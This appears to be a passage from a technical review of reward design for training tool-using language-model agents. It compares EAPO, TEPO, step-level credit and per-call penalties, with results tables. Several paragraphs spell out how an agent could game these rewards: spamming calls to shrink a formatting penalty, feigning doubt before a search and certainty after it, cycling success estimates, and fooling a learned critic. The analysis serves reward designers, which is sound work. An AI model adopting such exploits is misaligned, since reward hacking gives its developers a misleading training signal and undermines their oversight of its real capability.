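EAPO then reduces the reward for extra calls, mostly on easier questions. Let d be the share of rollouts that failed, c the number of calls in a rollout, and c_min the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout. The original reward R becomes

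R′ = [d + (1 − d) · e^(−β(c − c_min))] · R

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rollouts without calls keep their full reward. Suppose β is 0.5 (an illustrative value). If 12 of the 16 rollouts succeed, one extra call lowers the reward for a correct answer from 1 to about 0.70. If only two succeed, it lowers the reward to 0.95, so the agent can keep experimenting on hard questions.

Chen and colleagues compared EAPO with GRPO on five mathematics tests and four sets of factual questions. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

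| Method | Mathematics accuracy | Calls per problem | Factual F1 | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.2 | 0.96 | 46.8 | 2.87 |
| EAPO | 63.5 | 0.99 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

Accuracy improved on both kinds of task, but the agent made fewer calls only on the factual questions. GSM8K is the clearest test of whether it learned not to act, because the untrained model already solved 90.2% of those problems without tools. After EAPO, the model solved 92.0% and still made an average of 1.01 calls per problem. One possible reason is that it was trained to answer unaided under an instruction that forbade tools, and this training may not carry over to prompts that allow them. EAPO also gives some tokens more weight according to the model's confidence, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unaided rollouts.

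The formula leaves several openings for the agent:

- Wrong answers normally have a reward of zero, so extra calls cost nothing when the agent fails.
- The penalty fades as calls accumulate. In the example with 12 successes, the first extra call costs 0.30 and the tenth costs about 0.003.
- Badly formatted rollouts have a reward of −1, and the formula shrinks this as well. After ten extra calls, the loss is only about 0.26. As written, the method therefore makes spam a way to soften a formatting penalty.

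It can also discourage useful calls. If a search raises the success rate from 80% to 90% and β = 0.5, a correct answer after one search earns a reward of about 0.65 whenever a rollout without a search has also succeeded. The average reward is then 0.59 with a search and 0.80 without one.

### Entropy as a sign of a useful call

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, use the model's own uncertainty as evidence of whether a tool call was useful. Their method, TEPO, averages the entropy of the model's next-token predictions over the reasoning just before a call, and again just after it. They expect a good result to leave the model less uncertain.

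Another model first rated calls as good or bad. In Qwen3-8B, entropy fell by an average of 0.025 after good calls and rose by 0.019 after bad ones. The pattern was less consistent in Llama-3.1-8B, where entropy on search tasks rose slightly even after good calls, though much less than after bad ones.

TEPO has two versions. If a rollout makes n calls and m of them reduce entropy, the sparse version multiplies the answer's F1 by m/n. If there are no calls, the reward is just F1. The dense version gives each call its own reward:

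r = F1 · (1 + α) if entropy fell, and r = F1 if it didn't

where α is the size of the bonus. It normalises these rewards across all the calls in a group, then gives each call's advantage to the reasoning that led to it. Calls in the same rollout can therefore receive different credit.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on two mathematics competitions and three sets of factual questions:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Calls | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Calls |
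|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.9 | 1.97 | 36.4 | 2.02 |
| TEPO, sparse | 37.8 | 1.64 | 36.4 | 1.66 |
| TEPO, dense | 42.4 | 3.99 | 39.0 | 3.60 |

The sparse version used about 17% fewer calls than GRPO with similar accuracy. Li and colleagues report a 72% reduction compared with the average of all their baselines, but they appear to have divided the difference by TEPO's number of calls. Dividing by the baselines' number instead gives 35% for Qwen and 48% for Llama. The baseline averages also include models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

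The dense version was more accurate but made about twice as many calls as GRPO. For Qwen, the entire average gain over GRPO came from the two mathematics competitions, which have only 30 problems each. The changes on the three factual datasets cancelled each other out.

Lower entropy means the model is more confident, which can happen for bad reasons. A misleading search result can make it confidently wrong, although multiplying by F1 limits the reward for that. On an easy question, a search that confirms what the model already knows can lower its entropy and earn the full bonus. The model also writes the text on both sides of the call, so it could learn to express doubt before a search and certainty afterwards. The dense version would reinforce this directly, because it gives the credit to the text before the call.

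The sparse version doesn't penalise the number of calls, since ten calls that all reduce entropy earn as much as one. It can also be too harsh, because a correct answer after a single useful call earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, if that call raised entropy.

### Credit for each step

TEPO's dense version is one form of step-level credit, which avoids giving every call in a rollout the same advantage. A more direct form rewards each step for how much it changes the estimated chance of success. For example:

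| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Search finds the missing fact | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Search repeats the last query | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent answers correctly | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

The useful search gets most of the credit, and the repeated search gets none. The credits add up to 0.7, which is the final result minus the initial estimate, whatever route the agent takes.

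This is potential-based shaping with the estimated chance of success as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged if the designer applies it correctly. Two small changes would remove this guarantee. If the designer rewards increases in the estimate but doesn't penalize decreases, the agent can gain reward by repeatedly lowering and raising the estimate, like the cyclist riding in circles. TEPO's dense version has this weakness because a call that raises entropy loses the bonus but doesn't cancel an earlier one. If the designer instead gives the estimate itself as a reward at every step, the agent receives 0.9 each time it repeats a query after finding the fact, so ten repetitions would add up to 9, far more than the reward for the correct answer.

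To estimate how much a call helps, the designer can restart the agent from just before and just after the call and compare how often it succeeds. Measuring the change to within 0.1 (two standard errors) takes about 200 attempts from each point when success is near 50%. A learned critic needs less computation, but the agent can exploit its mistakes, for instance by writing text that sounds as if it has solved the problem. Even perfect estimates, like any correctly applied potential, don't give the agent an incentive to keep practising with a tool it still uses badly.

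If the designer knows in advance what a good call looks like, the program can score the call directly. For zooming, Dong and colleagues compare the area the model selected with the area that contains the object:

score = 2·TP / (2·TP + 0.1·FP + FN)

TP is the overlap between the selected area and the object's area, FP is the extra area the model included, and FN is the part of the object's area it missed. The score penalizes extra area less than missed area because missing the object does more harm. A selection that contains the whole object but covers ten times its area still scores 0.69. The model can therefore get a decent score from vague zooms, though precise ones score higher.

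Half of Dong and colleagues' tool reward depends on the best call in the rollout, so extra calls can raise this half but never lower it. The other half depends on the image the model names in its answer. They found that the first half encourages exploration but may reward irrelevant steps, while the second encourages relevance but makes good calls harder to discover. This approach also requires labelled examples of good calls, which are easier to get for zooming than for searching the web.

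### Charging for calls

The simplest way to discourage unnecessary calls is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each one. A penalty of 0.05 makes a single search worthwhile only if it raises success by more than five percentage points. This eliminates pointless searches on easy questions, but also searches that help only slightly.

A penalty on the action does the most damage early in training. In the search example, an agent that can't tell the questions apart already has an average outcome gap of −0.02. A penalty of 0.05 lowers it to −0.07, so the agent abandons search faster and has less time to learn when it helps. Once the agent searches only on questions where searching raises success from 30% to 70%, the same penalty barely matters. A designer who wants both incentives could therefore start with a bonus and add a penalty after the agent has become selective.

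Penalizing calls only when the answer is correct discourages them less on hard questions. Suppose six searches raise the success rate from 20% to 45%. With a flat penalty of 0.05 per search, searching earns 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, less than the 0.20 from answering unaided. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, searching earns 0.45 × 0.70 ≈ 0.32, so the agent keeps searching. Conditioning on correctness suits penalties better than bonuses, because both are largest on questions the agent usually gets right, where a penalty is most useful and a bonus most harmful. However, the agent can make unlimited calls in failed attempts without penalty.

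The evidence on how much penalising tool calls reduces accuracy is mixed. The penalty on Python calls described earlier removed most of the calls with little loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that uniform penalties suppress useful calls on hard questions. They give OTC, a method that penalises tool use, as an example, but don't include it in their main comparisons.

Li and colleagues compare OTC's published results with those of other search agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. OTC's two versions made 1.05 and 1.76 calls per question and answered 26.9% and 29.9% correctly. Search-R1, which rewards only the answer, made 4.51 calls and scored 23.8%. The sparse version of TEPO made 2.24 calls and scored 38.8%. These figures show that an agent with a penalty can make far fewer calls than Search-R1 without being less accurate, but they don't isolate the penalty's effect because the methods used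 different training procedures.

With GRPO, even a tiny penalty per call can be too strong. In a group where every rollout fails, a flat penalty gives the largest advantages to the rollouts with the fewest calls, which discourages searching on the hardest questions. Penalizing calls only when the answer is correct avoids this, but the problem remains in groups where every rollout succeeds. Suppose a search raises the success rate from 95% to 99%, and four of eight rollouts search. All eight succeed in about 78% of groups, and in those groups the rollouts that don't search get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. This outweighs the signal from groups where an unaided answer fails, so training discourages searching even if the penalty is only 0.001. Not dividing the advantages by the standard deviation prevents this.
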